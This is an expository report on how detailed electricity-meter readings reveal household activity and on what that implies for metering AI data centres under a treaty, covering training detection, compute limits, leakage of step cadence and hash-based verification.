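An observer can learn how people live from a home's total power use, without a catalogue of its appliances. For *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter* (2010), Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues recorded the total power of three homes every second for two months. A standard clustering program grouped similar stretches of the record without knowing what caused them. The researchers then filtered out machines that run by themselves, which they identified from periods when nobody seemed to be home. High and rapidly changing power in the remaining record showed when people were home and awake.

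The researchers identified the patterns using diaries that the residents had kept for at least three days. In the record of one breakfast, they could clearly distinguish a stove, a coffee maker, a toaster and two computer screens. With one reading every 30 seconds, the same breakfast revealed little about the separate appliances. The researchers thought that hourly readings could still show whether someone had stayed home on a sick day. When a thief broke into one researcher's car during the study, the record was useful because it showed exactly when the motion-activated light in the carport came on.

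Readings can even reveal what a single appliance is doing. Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues (2012), in *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles*, studied a German home whose commercial smart meter took a reading every two seconds. Many televisions dim their backlight in dark scenes, and on the household's set a white picture drew about 70 watts more than a black one. The researchers calculated the brightness of every frame of a film, used it to predict the television's power curve, and averaged that curve over two-second periods. They then searched the meter's record for stretches with the same shape.

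With no large appliance running, the correlation between predicted and measured power was between 0.93 and 0.98 for the first five minutes of three productions, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers searched for matches among 653 films and programmes, so they could identify only titles they already had. At the settings they recommend, the program identified 11 of 12 five-minute excerpts with one false match according to their text, but 8 of 12 with no false matches according to their table.

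Other appliances produced about 35 false matches a day in a household of four. Requiring matches to two excerpts from the same film eliminated them. The method failed on one of the six televisions tested, and it rarely worked on recorded news or talk shows, whose brightness hardly changes. Live television was easier to identify because an observer knows when each scene airs and has only a few dozen channels to compare. In *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation* (2020), a program that compared a house's total power with 20 reference channels identified the right one 93.6 percent of the time.

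### What longer intervals hide

The simplest protection is to take fewer readings. Eibl and Engel (2015), in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, found that the detection of an appliance declines once the interval between readings exceeds half the time the appliance stays on:

Δt > t_on / 2

Here Δt is the interval and t_on is the appliance's running time. An appliance that runs for at least two intervals always fills at least one of them completely, whenever it starts. If each reading is an average over its interval, at least one reading therefore shows the appliance's full power. For a kettle that runs for three minutes, intervals longer than 90 seconds may leave no reading that shows its full power. Heating that runs for four hours still shows its full power in readings taken every two hours.

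Eibl and Engel measured an observer's success by the F-score, which combines precision (the share of reported uses that really happened) with recall (the share of real uses that the observer reported):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A lower F-score means better protection. In *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) found that with readings every 15 minutes, the observer could no longer detect most appliances, apart from lighting. Most of the loss was in recall. The observer missed more uses as the interval between readings grew, but the uses it did report were about as reliable as before.

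Radovanovic and colleagues then tested what machine learning could infer about the household itself. They had a year of 15-minute readings from 1,208 homes in Upper Austria and the residents' answers to a questionnaire. A classifier had to predict eight facts about a home from a single week of readings. These included whether the home was an apartment and whether it had a heat pump. The researchers scored the classifier by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

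With 15-minute readings, the best scores were between 0.60 and 0.65, for predicting whether a home had a heat pump, was an apartment or was larger than 100 square metres. Hourly readings were almost as good. The score for homes with more than two residents, for example, fell only from 0.57 to 0.54. Most scores dropped as the interval grew from two hours to a day, and changed little after that. Scores for the three best-predicted facts levelled off at about 0.36, even when the classifier received only one number for the whole week.

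A home's size affects its electricity use all the time, and the classifier inferred it mainly from the lowest reading. Detecting swimming pools depended more on the interval between readings, because the classifier relied partly on variations within the day, such as pumps running at night. Long intervals therefore hide events much better than they hide lasting characteristics.

### Hiding one home among many

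Encryption protects readings from eavesdroppers, but the supplier has to decrypt them. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* points out that the legitimate recipient may be the party the customer fears. A verifier is in the same position as the supplier. One solution is to combine the readings of several homes cryptographically, so that the supplier can read only their sum.

A British industry body concluded that combining two homes was enough. Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues (2017), in *Two Is Not Enough*, tested that claim with a guessing game. The observer receives two homes' power records for one day, and then the sum of a group that contains one of the two. It has to guess which. Its advantage is

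Adv = |P(guess A | A is in the sum) − P(guess A | B is in the sum)|

The observer's advantage (Adv) is how often the observer names home A when A is in the sum, minus how often the observer names A when B is in the sum instead. An advantage of 0 means guessing, and 1 means certainty. If each home is equally likely to be in the sum, the observer guesses correctly with probability (1 + Adv) / 2. The table gives the results for 15-minute readings from American homes.

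| Homes in the sum | Observer's advantage | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 97% |
| 5 | 79% | 90% |
| 10 | 63% | 82% |
| 23 | 50% | 75% |
| 92 | 20% | 60% |
| 258 | 10% | 55% |

The figures for the largest groups are imprecise because each comes from only 5,000 simulated rounds. The game also favors the observer, who already has the exact record to look for. But Buescher and colleagues used only simple guessing rules, and a better rule would have raised the advantage. Appliances with high power peaks, such as electric furnaces, were detectable even when the readings from more than ten homes were added together.

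Taking readings less often gave households limited protection. With two homes, the observer still had an advantage of about 50 percent when readings came four hours apart, and with ten or more homes the interval made little difference. A longer record helped the observer. With ten homes, its advantage was 63 percent for a full day but 41 to 44 percent for any six-hour part of it.

### Measuring the information that remains

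A guessing game covers one question at a time. Rajagopalan, Sankar and colleagues (2011), in *Smart Meter Privacy*, wanted a measure that did not depend on the observer's method, and Sankar and colleagues published the full version of the theory in 2013. Let X be the true load, Y whatever the household wants to keep private, and Z the altered readings that the supplier receives. Over n readings, the leakage L is

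L = (1/n) × I(Y; Z) = (1/n) × [H(Y) − H(Y | Z)]

H(Y) is the observer's uncertainty about the private fact, in bits, before seeing the readings, and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference, I(Y; Z), is the mutual information. It is the leakage measure introduced at the start, without the allowance for facts the observer was entitled to learn or already knew.

Altering the readings also makes them less useful. Rajagopalan and colleagues measured that cost by the average squared error D:

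D = (1/n) × [the sum over all readings of E(X − Z)²]

where E denotes the expected value. Their problem was to find the smallest leakage for a given error. They solved it for a load that varies according to a bell curve, with each reading partly predictable from earlier ones. The best method splits the load into slow and fast rhythms, removes the weak ones entirely and reports the strong ones with a small error.

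If the load itself is the secret, a pattern with a standard deviation of s watts, reported with a typical error of e watts, leaks log₂(s/e) bits per reading of that pattern, or nothing if e is as large as s. With an error of 100 watts, a slow daily pattern of 400 watts leaks two bits per reading, while rapid variations of 50 watts are hidden. This works well for homes because the supplier still gets the daily pattern it needs to plan generation, but can't detect many of the small appliances.

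*Universal Mutual Information Privacy Guarantees for Smart Meters* (2019) measures leakage by mutual information, partly because it suits an observer who updates probabilities as readings come in. But mutual information is an average, so a low value can hide a rare but serious leak. If the readings reveal all of a ten-bit secret on one day in a thousand and nothing on the other days, the average leakage is only 0.01 bits a day.

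### Adding noise, and what it costs

Differential privacy guards against such rare cases by limiting how much any one household can affect what the supplier sees. In 2011 Gergely Ács and Claude Castelluccia proposed a version for smart meters. Each meter adds a small random amount to its reading and encrypts the result so that the supplier can decrypt only the sum. The random amounts combine into noise large enough to hide any single home. If x and x′ are two sets of readings that differ in one home only, and M is the noisy sum, then for every set of possible results S

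P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S)

Changing one home's reading can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, the limit is 1.65 times.

The noise usually follows a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve with width Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one home can change the sum. If Δ is 10 kilowatts and ε is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 kilowatts. That is 6 percent of the total for 1,000 homes that average half a kilowatt each, but almost three times the total for 20 such homes.

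Repeated readings weaken the guarantee. A home that affects all 288 five-minute readings in a day may have a combined ε of 288 × 0.5 = 144, and a limit of e^144 is too loose to protect anyone. Under this simple rule of adding the ε values, keeping the whole day's ε at 0.5 would require 288 times as much noise, or about 8 megawatts on a total of half a megawatt. Tighter accounting reduces the noise needed, but every further reading still weakens the protection.

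### Flattening the load with a battery

A household can also change its actual draw instead of the reported figure. If x_t is what the appliances use at time t and b_t is the rate at which a battery charges, the meter records

y_t = x_t + b_t

with b_t negative while the battery discharges. The leakage is then the mutual information between the appliances' load and the meter's readings, (1/n) × I(X; Y), with Y now standing for the metered series. The readings are accurate, so the supplier can still bill correctly.

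The battery's capacity limits how much energy use it can hide. A battery that stores one kilowatt-hour can hide a two-kilowatt kettle that runs briefly, but it can cover a two-kilowatt heater for only half an hour. If the battery always holds the draw constant for as long as it can, an observer who sees a sudden change can infer that the battery is full or empty. Rajagopalan and colleagues describe an analysis of a simplified home that draws either one unit of power or none at each moment. In that analysis, suitable random charging rules leaked less information than a fixed rule.

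Hart foresaw this defence in 1989 and disliked it. The observer could tell that somebody was masking the load, and the first buyers of the equipment would probably be the people with the most to hide, such as a counterfeiter trying to conceal a printing press.

### A parliament and a court respond

In 2007 the Dutch government announced that all seven million homes in the country would have smart meters by 2013, and it expected little resistance. The blog post *Thus spiking battery sales for adult toys* (Spybusters, 2010) describes the opposition that followed. The meters could report as often as every 15 minutes. People feared that thieves, marketers and the police would use the readings, and called the devices "espionage meters". In 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to approve compulsory installation, and the government made the meters optional.

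Residents of Naperville, Illinois, had no such choice. The city owned the electricity company, took readings every 15 minutes and kept them for up to three years. A residents' group sued, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in 2018 (*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*). According to the digital rights group EFF, it was the first case on whether the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, protects smart-meter data.

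All three judges agreed that collecting the data was a search. They found the meter readings at least as revealing as the images from a thermal camera that police had pointed at a house in an earlier case. They rejected the city's argument that residents had given up their privacy by choosing to buy electricity. Because the case had not reached trial, the court assumed that the group's account of what the readings revealed was true.

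But the court held that the search was reasonable. Utility staff collected the data, not the police, and the city had promised not to hand it over without a warrant or court order. Modernising the grid also served a substantial public interest. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the meters took readings more often or if the police could obtain the data more easily.

A treaty could set the same conditions by specifying the interval between readings, their permitted purpose and who may see them. It could not adopt the Dutch solution of letting people opt out, because operators with something to hide would do so. It also could not rely on lawsuits, the American solution. A company in Illinois can sue a city that breaks its promises, but a domestic court has little power over a foreign government that has already copied the readings.

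### How far the analogy with an AI facility holds

Hart's method works because a home has a few dozen appliances that differ from one another. In a training cluster with thousands of nearly identical chips, a 600-watt step could come from any of them. *Multiresolution Transient Event Detector for Nonintrusive Load Monitoring* (2016) reports a similar difficulty in commercial and industrial buildings, where engineers deliberately make loads behave alike, so changes between steady power levels are less useful for telling them apart. It therefore studies the brief surges that occur when equipment starts up.

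An observer of a training run, however, has little reason to care which chip is active. The television experiments are a closer parallel, because the observer already knew which device was running and wanted to know what it was processing. Those experiments succeeded with a signal of about 70 watts, little background noise and a library of known films to compare against. A large training run gives a strong signal, often with little background noise, but the observer would have no reference recording of an unreleased model.

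Household appliances also switch on and off independently, which is why summing readings over many homes protects privacy. Summing over 258 homes reduced an observer's advantage to 10 percent, but summing over 258 chips in a training run, or even 258,000, would not give the same protection because the chips act together. The protection would depend on the number of unrelated jobs of similar size, which may be close to one at a site built for a single large run.

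Synchronisation also disrupts the trade-off between privacy and usefulness that Rajagopalan and colleagues found. Their method removes weak rhythms and keeps strong ones, but in a training cluster the training step may be the strongest rhythm. A meter designed by their rule would then report it accurately. The problem is that their measure of usefulness rewards an accurate copy of the load. A verifier that needs only the total energy could accept large errors in the rhythm, so a different filter would be best.

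The observer is also likely to be more capable than the burglars, advertisers and electricity companies considered in most household studies, which used ordinary statistical software. Hart wrote that he had no evidence that governments monitored foreign embassies this way, but that he would be surprised if they had not long done so. Methods also improve after the readings have been taken. An earlier technique scored 0.18 when predicting the size of a home from half-hourly readings, while the one used by Radovanovic and colleagues scored more than 0.6. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different homes, but it is a reason not to let a rival store detailed readings for years.

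An AI operator, however, can reshape its load far more thoroughly than a household can, and may do so anyway to protect the grid. This weakens Hart's objection, because a flat load need not look suspicious when every large site has one. An electricity company can still bill correctly when a customer hides a kettle's electricity use, but a verifier may need the pattern that smoothing removes, so an agreement would have to say how much smoothing it allows.

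An electricity supplier can forecast demand from the total use of a thousand homes, and differential privacy can add enough noise to that total to hide any one home's use. The biggest difference with treaty meters is that only a few sites can train a frontier model. A verifier also has to know which of them broke the agreement, so it can't simply add their readings together. Noise large enough to hide everything one site does would also hide a violation there.

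The small number of sites does give operators some protection of a different kind. Radovanovic and colleagues trained their classifier on hundreds of homes whose residents had answered a questionnaire, but no observer has hundreds of frontier data centers with known contents. A rival would have to rely more on physical reasoning or on examples from its own machines. A state that trains frontier models would have such examples and could make more.

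## How coarse a meter can be and still detect a violation

An electricity company can bill a customer from a single total, but an AI agreement may forbid activities that can't be detected from a total. Its drafters can limit information leakage by finding, for each prohibition, the least detailed measurement that detects a violation, and then checking what else that measurement reveals.

The detection rate is the share of violations that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of lawful activity that does. To clear itself after a false alarm, an operator may have to show the verifier more of its confidential work. An operator that deliberately disguises its training can lower the detection rates reported below, in some tests to less than half, though most disguises researchers have tried make training slower or less efficient.

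The table gives the coarsest measurement that experiments or simulations support for each task.

| Task | Position | Readings | What else they reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce a limit on energy | Site input | One total per period | Rough amount of computing |
| Spot undeclared training | Site input | 2 per second, averaged over at most half a second (simulated) | Step cadence and every change in it |
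| Spot undeclared training | Sensors inside every chip | Nine quantities, once per second | Memory use and data traffic of each chip |
| Spot undeclared training | Probe on a chip's supply cable | 38,000 per second; slower rates untested | Possibly the network's layers |
| Check that work matches a declaration | Probe on a chip's supply cable | 200,000 per second; slower rates untested | Possibly the layers, and when the work changes |

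### Limits on energy and computation

To check a limit on energy, a verifier needs only one meter at the site's input, read at the start and end of the period. More frequent readings would reveal a violation sooner. If an agreement allowed 10,000 megawatt-hours per quarter, the hypothetical 14-megawatt cluster could exceed the limit after 30 days, and the verifier would find out two months later. Weekly readings would cut that delay to at most a week.

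Even a weekly total can reveal when a training run began. Suppose the site draws 4 megawatts when idle and 14 while training, which an observer could work out from the weeks before and after. A week with t idle hours followed by training uses 4t + 14(168 − t) megawatt-hours. A total of 1,512 gives t = 84, so the run began halfway through the week. If the total were accurate to 1 percent, the estimated starting time would be accurate to about an hour and a half. Restarts or other jobs would spoil the calculation, but a site built for one large run may have few of them.

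A limit on training compute is much harder to check from energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computing an energy total could fail to exclude. The verifier has to accept any amount of energy that the declared work might honestly have needed. If the work actually ran at the cheap end of that range, the operator can spend the difference on something else. The hidden work H, as a share of what the chips could do at full speed, is at most

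H = [h × (r_max − r_min) + o] / r_hidden

Here h is the share of the chips' capacity that the declared work uses. Each declared operation uses between r_min and r_max of energy, each hidden operation uses at least r_hidden, and o allows for uncertainty about the chips' idle power. For 16-bit work on an A100 GPU, the researchers measured an r_min of 1.10 and an r_max of 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden operations use the least energy on 8-bit numbers, which makes r_hidden 0.51, and o is about 0.13.

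The hidden work must also fit into the capacity that the declared work leaves free. The A100 can run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so this limit is 2 × (1 − h). The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. On this calculation, an operator using 42 percent of its chips' capacity for declared work could hide more operations than the chips could perform in 16-bit arithmetic if they did nothing else.

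The calculation assumes that every quantity takes the value most favourable to the operator at the same time, which may be impossible. In the researchers' experiments, two runs with the same declared work used the same total energy, even though one also did hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. If the same shares held for the hypothetical cluster, the worst-case hidden work in one month would be between 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25 operations, enough to break a limit of 10^25 unnoticed.

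Reading the meter more often would not help in this model. Because the energy used per operation can vary from moment to moment, a detailed power record contains no more information about total computing than the total energy does. Kimpson and colleagues expect the energy per operation to vary less freely on real chips, so detail might help somewhat. Until someone measures how much, detailed readings are hard to justify for enforcing a compute limit.

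### Recognising training from a single chip

To find undeclared training, the verifier has to tell it apart from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this by clamping a current probe around the supply cables of their H200 GPU and taking ten million readings per second. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 covered 17 open-weight language models, each recorded during inference and three forms of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting, copying data and leaving the chip idle.

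A classifier first decided whether a recording showed AI work and, if so, whether it was training or inference. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The inference recordings covered models processing prompts but not generating replies.

When the researchers then kept only one in 256 readings, or about 38,000 per second, accuracy was 94.6 percent. It varied between 92 and 97 percent at the rates between this and the full rate, so the small drop means little. Almost all of the signal's power lay below 20 kHz, and the phases of a training step differed most clearly below 200 Hz. A much slower meter might therefore work, but the researchers did not test one. Their probe also can't register changes slower than 34 Hz, so it can't detect the rate at which training steps repeat in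 a large run.

Cutting the rate to 38,000 readings per second would do little to hide the operator's network architectures. Maia and colleagues reconstructed architectures from 47,000 readings per second, and Xiao and colleagues did so from 10,000.

Detection can work with far fewer readings if they cover more than power. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took once-per-second readings of nine quantities that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves. Besides power and temperature, these include clock speeds, memory in use, and the data entering and leaving the chip. The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and five seconds of readings were almost as good as thirty. When trained on eight kinds of GPU and tested on the ninth, it was at least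 99 percent accurate on undisguised work.

About 3 percent of the non-training work looked like training. On a site with 10,000 chips serving customers, that would cause about 300 false alarms at any moment. But a verifier could ignore scattered alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands at once.

These readings contain no weights, training data or hyperparameters, so Rahman and Tajdari call them privacy-preserving, but an observer may still be able to infer such facts from them. Chaudhuri and colleagues recognised families of language models from a chip's power and temperature alone, though they used seven readings per second. Memory use also gives a clue to a model's size. With common settings, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, of which 14 go into a checkpoint and two hold the gradient. A chip with 64 GB in use would then hold at most 4 billion parameters, and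 a replica spread over 64 such chips at most 256 billion.

The operator also owns the chips that produce these readings, so a verifier could trust the readings only with tamper-resistant hardware and software. Kimpson and colleagues point out that these do not yet exist.

### How averaging weakens the step cadence

An external meter at the site's input avoids that problem, but it has to detect training from the combined power of the whole site. The clearest sign is the step cadence, and the averaging window determines how much of it survives. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the amplitude of a rhythm with frequency f by

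|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

The factor is close to 1 when the window is much shorter than one cycle and falls to 0 when the window covers exactly one cycle. In longer windows, the factor rises and falls but never exceeds 1/(πfτ). The table shows the share of the amplitude that remains for three cadences.

| Averaging window | 0.9 Hz (1.1-second steps) | 0.2 Hz (5-second steps) | 0.1 Hz (10-second steps) |
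|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 second | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 2 seconds | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 1 minute | under 0.006 | under 0.03 | under 0.06 |
| 15 minutes | under 0.0004 | under 0.002 | under 0.004 |

Fifteen-minute averages would shrink a 5-megawatt power oscillation at 0.9 Hz to less than 2 kilowatts. Shorter averaging windows hide oscillations much less consistently. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) says the steps of large language-model runs take one to ten seconds. One-second averages would hide most of the oscillation from a run near the fast end of that range, but almost none of it from a run with five-second steps. A verifier has to choose a meter that can detect the fastest run it wants to catch, and that meter will record slower runs in more detail than the verifier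 needs.

### The minimum meter for a whole site

The minimum given earlier for a site meter comes from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a large site, so they simulated one with Ko and Zhu's model of training power. In half of the simulated recordings, one training run dominated the AI load, and in the other half inference replaced that run. Both halves also contained eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs.

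The simulated cadence drifted, as it does in real runs, which makes simple tests unreliable. A test for a sharp peak at a single frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a steady cadence, but only 23 percent when the cadence typically strayed by 0.4 Hz.

The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar that can follow a changing tone. Their tracker cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies in each piece. It then finds the path from piece to piece with the highest score:

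V = (1/n) × max [sum of L(k_j, j) − sum of |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

Here n is the number of pieces, and k_j is the number, from 1 to 23, of the frequency that the path takes in piece j. L is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median for the piece. Each move to a neighbouring frequency lowers the score by one point. A training run scores highly because its strong oscillation continues from one piece to the next. Inference produces only scattered strong oscillations, and a path that jumps between them loses points for every jump.

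With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the tracker detected every run whose cadence strayed by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent of runs in the most extreme case, 1.5 Hz. A 1 percent rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a lawful site, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. A version of the test that combined evidence from successive recordings raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

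Detection fell sharply below two readings per second. The tracker worked almost perfectly at that rate, but it detected only 33 percent of runs at one reading per second and did no better than chance at one every two seconds. When a meter took 20 readings per second, the tracker detected 94 percent of runs with half-second averaging but only 32 percent with one-second averaging. Two readings per second are enough only because the tracker can still find cadences above 1 Hz by their aliases, the false lower frequencies that appear when sampling is too slow. A meter that filtered out fast changes before sampling would remove those aliases, so it would need about 3.4 readings per second.

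The half-second limit may partly reflect a weakness of the tracker, which compares each frequency with others in the same piece. One-second averaging preserves 86 percent of a rhythm's amplitude at 0.3 Hz but only 11 percent at 0.9 Hz, so slower fluctuations hide the cadence. An observer who knew the averaging window could divide each amplitude by the averaging factor and restore most of the cadence, provided the meter reported often and added little noise, and the simulated meter's noise was low enough. One-second averaging therefore gives the operator little protection if the meter still reports 20 times per second. If it reports only once per second, aliasing mixes the weakened cadence with slower changes in power, making them harder to separate.

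All of these results come from simulations. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against recordings. They also searched only between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, which excludes runs with steps longer than about 3.3 seconds and the 22-second rhythm in the rack recording that Jensen and colleagues used. A verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms by using longer pieces.

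The method can also mistake other regular loads for training, because it detects the regular schedule. The researchers simulated five such loads, including inference requests that arrived in waves. Three classifiers using the tracker's score or other features of the power readings each labelled at least 97 percent of these recordings as training.

When one run dominates a site's load, metering the whole site detects it almost as well as metering each rack, because the run's synchronised power swings add up. Site-level metering also hides which racks the run uses. Small runs are harder to find this way. The simulated background included four small training runs, each with 1.25 percent of the load, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that such runs counted as normal. Site-level metering therefore suits a rule against large runs only. A rule against small runs might require a meter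 on every rack, which would also reveal much more about how the operator divides its work.

### The same rhythm is both evidence and leak

The tracker's path records the step cadence over time, so a verifier that uses it to look for hidden training will also learn how long the steps of any permitted run take and when that changes. With the 10 percent random variation in Ko and Zhu's model, the average over N steps is accurate to about 10/√N percent. An hour at 0.9 Hz contains 3,240 steps, which is enough to measure the average step time to within 0.2 percent. Daily temperature changes would hide very small improvements, but a drop in step time from five seconds to four would be obvious.

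No sampling rate or averaging window removes this leak and keeps the evidence, because the leak and the evidence both depend on the same rhythm. Readings too coarse to show how fast the rhythm is are also too coarse to show that it exists. Aliasing is a small exception, since at exactly two readings per second a rhythm of 0.8 Hz looks the same as one of 1.2 Hz. But an observer with a rough idea of the step time could tell which was right, and a change in the rhythm's speed would be visible either way.

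Besides the cadence, frequent readings could help a rival guess what kind of model an operator was training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* compared the training of Llama 2, a language model, with that of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Power varied more for the image generator, particularly during tests of its progress, because each test required it to generate images in many steps.

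The local grid operator may already have some of this information. Many grid operators use phasor measurement units, which commonly report the state of the grid 30 or 60 times per second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) found them highly effective for monitoring oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 Hz, a range that includes most step cadences. One such instrument recorded power oscillations from a large load in Texas. A treaty meter could give a foreign government the same information. The instruments' filters also weaken faster oscillations. In a treaty meter, this would help hide the network's layers while preserving the step cadence, though Chatterjee and colleagues treat it as a drawback.

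New grid rules could hide the cadence from a verifier who meters the site's input, if data centers smooth their load to comply. California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) would limit large data centers to an average change of 20 megawatts per minute, measured over ten minutes. The grid operator is developing separate limits on faster power cycling.

### How declarations could help

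If operators declare what each site is used for, the verifier could choose a different meter for each one. At a site declared for inference only, an honest operator has no training cadence to protect, so a fast meter would mainly reveal how busy the service was. At a declared training site, the verifier already knows that training is happening and could rely on energy totals. The conflict remains at sites that do both, because a fast meter would also record the cadence of permitted training. Operators could avoid this by putting the two kinds of work in separate buildings, each with its own meter.

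Energy totals at a training site could still leave a great deal of computing hidden. Baker and colleagues propose reducing this amount by repeating parts of the declared work on trusted chips. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that if the verifier measured the energy used by the declared work this way, the most computing that could be hidden would fall from 1.16 to 0.34 of the chips' capacity. This assumes that the verifier's chips and the operator's differ by only about 0.05 picojoules per operation, and that the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips. Without the clock speed, the figure would stay near 1, and there is not yet a deployable way to check the clock speed from outside.

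The remaining gap depends on what the hidden work might be. Of the operations the researchers measured, those that used the least energy multiplied zeros, which produces nothing useful. If hidden work used at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers they measured, the figure would fall to 0.071, and a tighter estimate of idle power would reduce it to 0.059. For the hypothetical cluster, that would be 1.5 × 10^24 operations a month. But the trusted chips need the operator's code and data to repeat the declared work, and these are far more sensitive than its step cadence.

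Another approach is to compare the readings with earlier recordings of the declared work, as Scher and Thiergart proposed. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a small language model. A probe measured the supply current about 200,000 times per second, for 23.4 hours in total. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. A program used examples of these three activities, but none of training. It repeatedly divided the examples at random, and counted a new five-second stretch as unusual if only a few divisions separated it from the examples.

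The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training, some as short as five seconds, that alternated with declared inference. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate during normal service is still very uncertain.

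The method depends heavily on complete recordings. When the recordings covered only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, which a verifier would notice at once. Another mistake was harder to notice. The program learned from one set of recordings and used a second set to choose its alarm threshold, meaning how unusual a stretch had to be to raise an alarm. When idle time appeared only in the second set, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no false alarms that might have warned the verifier. Recordings from one day were also a poor guide to other days. In a rougher test that used a few minutes of text generation as the reference, 29 percent of text generation on other days looked undeclared.

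An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something the operator has not declared. A lawful change, such as faster software, could set it off, and the verifier would learn when the change happened. The experiment also took readings from a probe on the chip's own power supply, and used far more of them than the site-level tracker needs. It shows that declarations can replace examples of forbidden work, but not that a coarser meter would then be enough.

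### Occasional detailed checks

A meter could report only daily totals most of the time, then take ten readings per second for five minutes at a random moment each week. Four of these checks would fall within a month-long training run. If each check had a 96 percent chance of detecting the run while it was active, and the checks were independent, the chance that all four would miss it would be less than three in a million. If the run were active only half the time, that chance would be 7 percent.

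Daily checks would make that chance negligible, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per check, they would produce three or four false alarms a year, compared with about one every two years for weekly checks. Both schedules work only because large training runs last for weeks. A rule against runs of a few hours would require almost continuous monitoring.

A five-minute check each week would hide most restarts and checkpoints but would still measure the rate of training steps. At 0.9 steps per second, each check would cover 270 steps and give the average step time to within about 0.6 percent. If the operator shortened its steps by a fifth, a rival with access to the readings would learn of it within a week instead of within minutes.

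## Releasing verdicts instead of measurements

A detailed meter leaks little if its readings never leave the data center. The verifier would receive only the result of an agreed test on those readings, for example, that the site did no undeclared training that week.

In nuclear arms control, a detector that can confirm what a warhead is might also reveal how it works. A system called CIVET therefore analyses the radiation readings on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows inspectors only a go or no-go result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites CIVET as a model and sets out a similar arrangement for AI.

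### From captured traffic to a verdict

The arrangement relies on hashes, which are short, fixed-length fingerprints computed from records of any length. Changing one byte of a record changes its fingerprint, and there is no practical way to recover a long, unpredictable record from its fingerprint. A hash therefore acts as a commitment, because the operator cannot alter the record later without the verifier noticing.

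The steps for one customer's request are as follows:

1. The request reaches a group of servers through a tapped cable, and the reply leaves by the same cable, mixed with all the other traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in blocks and sends out only the hashes. A fibre splitter gives both sides identical copies. The tap adds no timestamps, because a rigged tap could hide data in their last digits, so each side notes when the hashes arrive.
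3. The operator keeps the traffic and recomputes every hash to check that the tap sent nothing else. It also writes a manifest of what each range of hashes contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching traffic into an isolated facility inside the data center.
5. At least three sets of computers in the facility, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes. They then rerun the model's calculation to see whether it gives the recorded reply.
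6. They test whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list. A result leaves only if the computers agree.

If the check passes, the verifier may receive only the hashes it asked about. If it fails, the result could identify the suspicious hashes. An operator that cannot produce the traffic for a hash fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different reply, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate.

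Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share p of the records would fail, the chance that n random checks catch at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching an operator that falsified 1 percent of its records. It needs 3,000 checks for the same chance of catching one that falsified 0.1 percent. These numbers don't depend on the size of the data center, but a single forbidden request among millions would almost certainly go undetected.

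The rerun must match the original to the last digit, and rounding on AI chips depends on the order in which they add numbers. The operator therefore has to supply the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, the batch size of each pass and how it divided the model. A rival would want most of these details, and a computer controlled by the verifier would handle them.

The scheme suits inference best, because a few hundred chips can serve customers with only one modest link to the outside. For training, the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the much faster links inside it.

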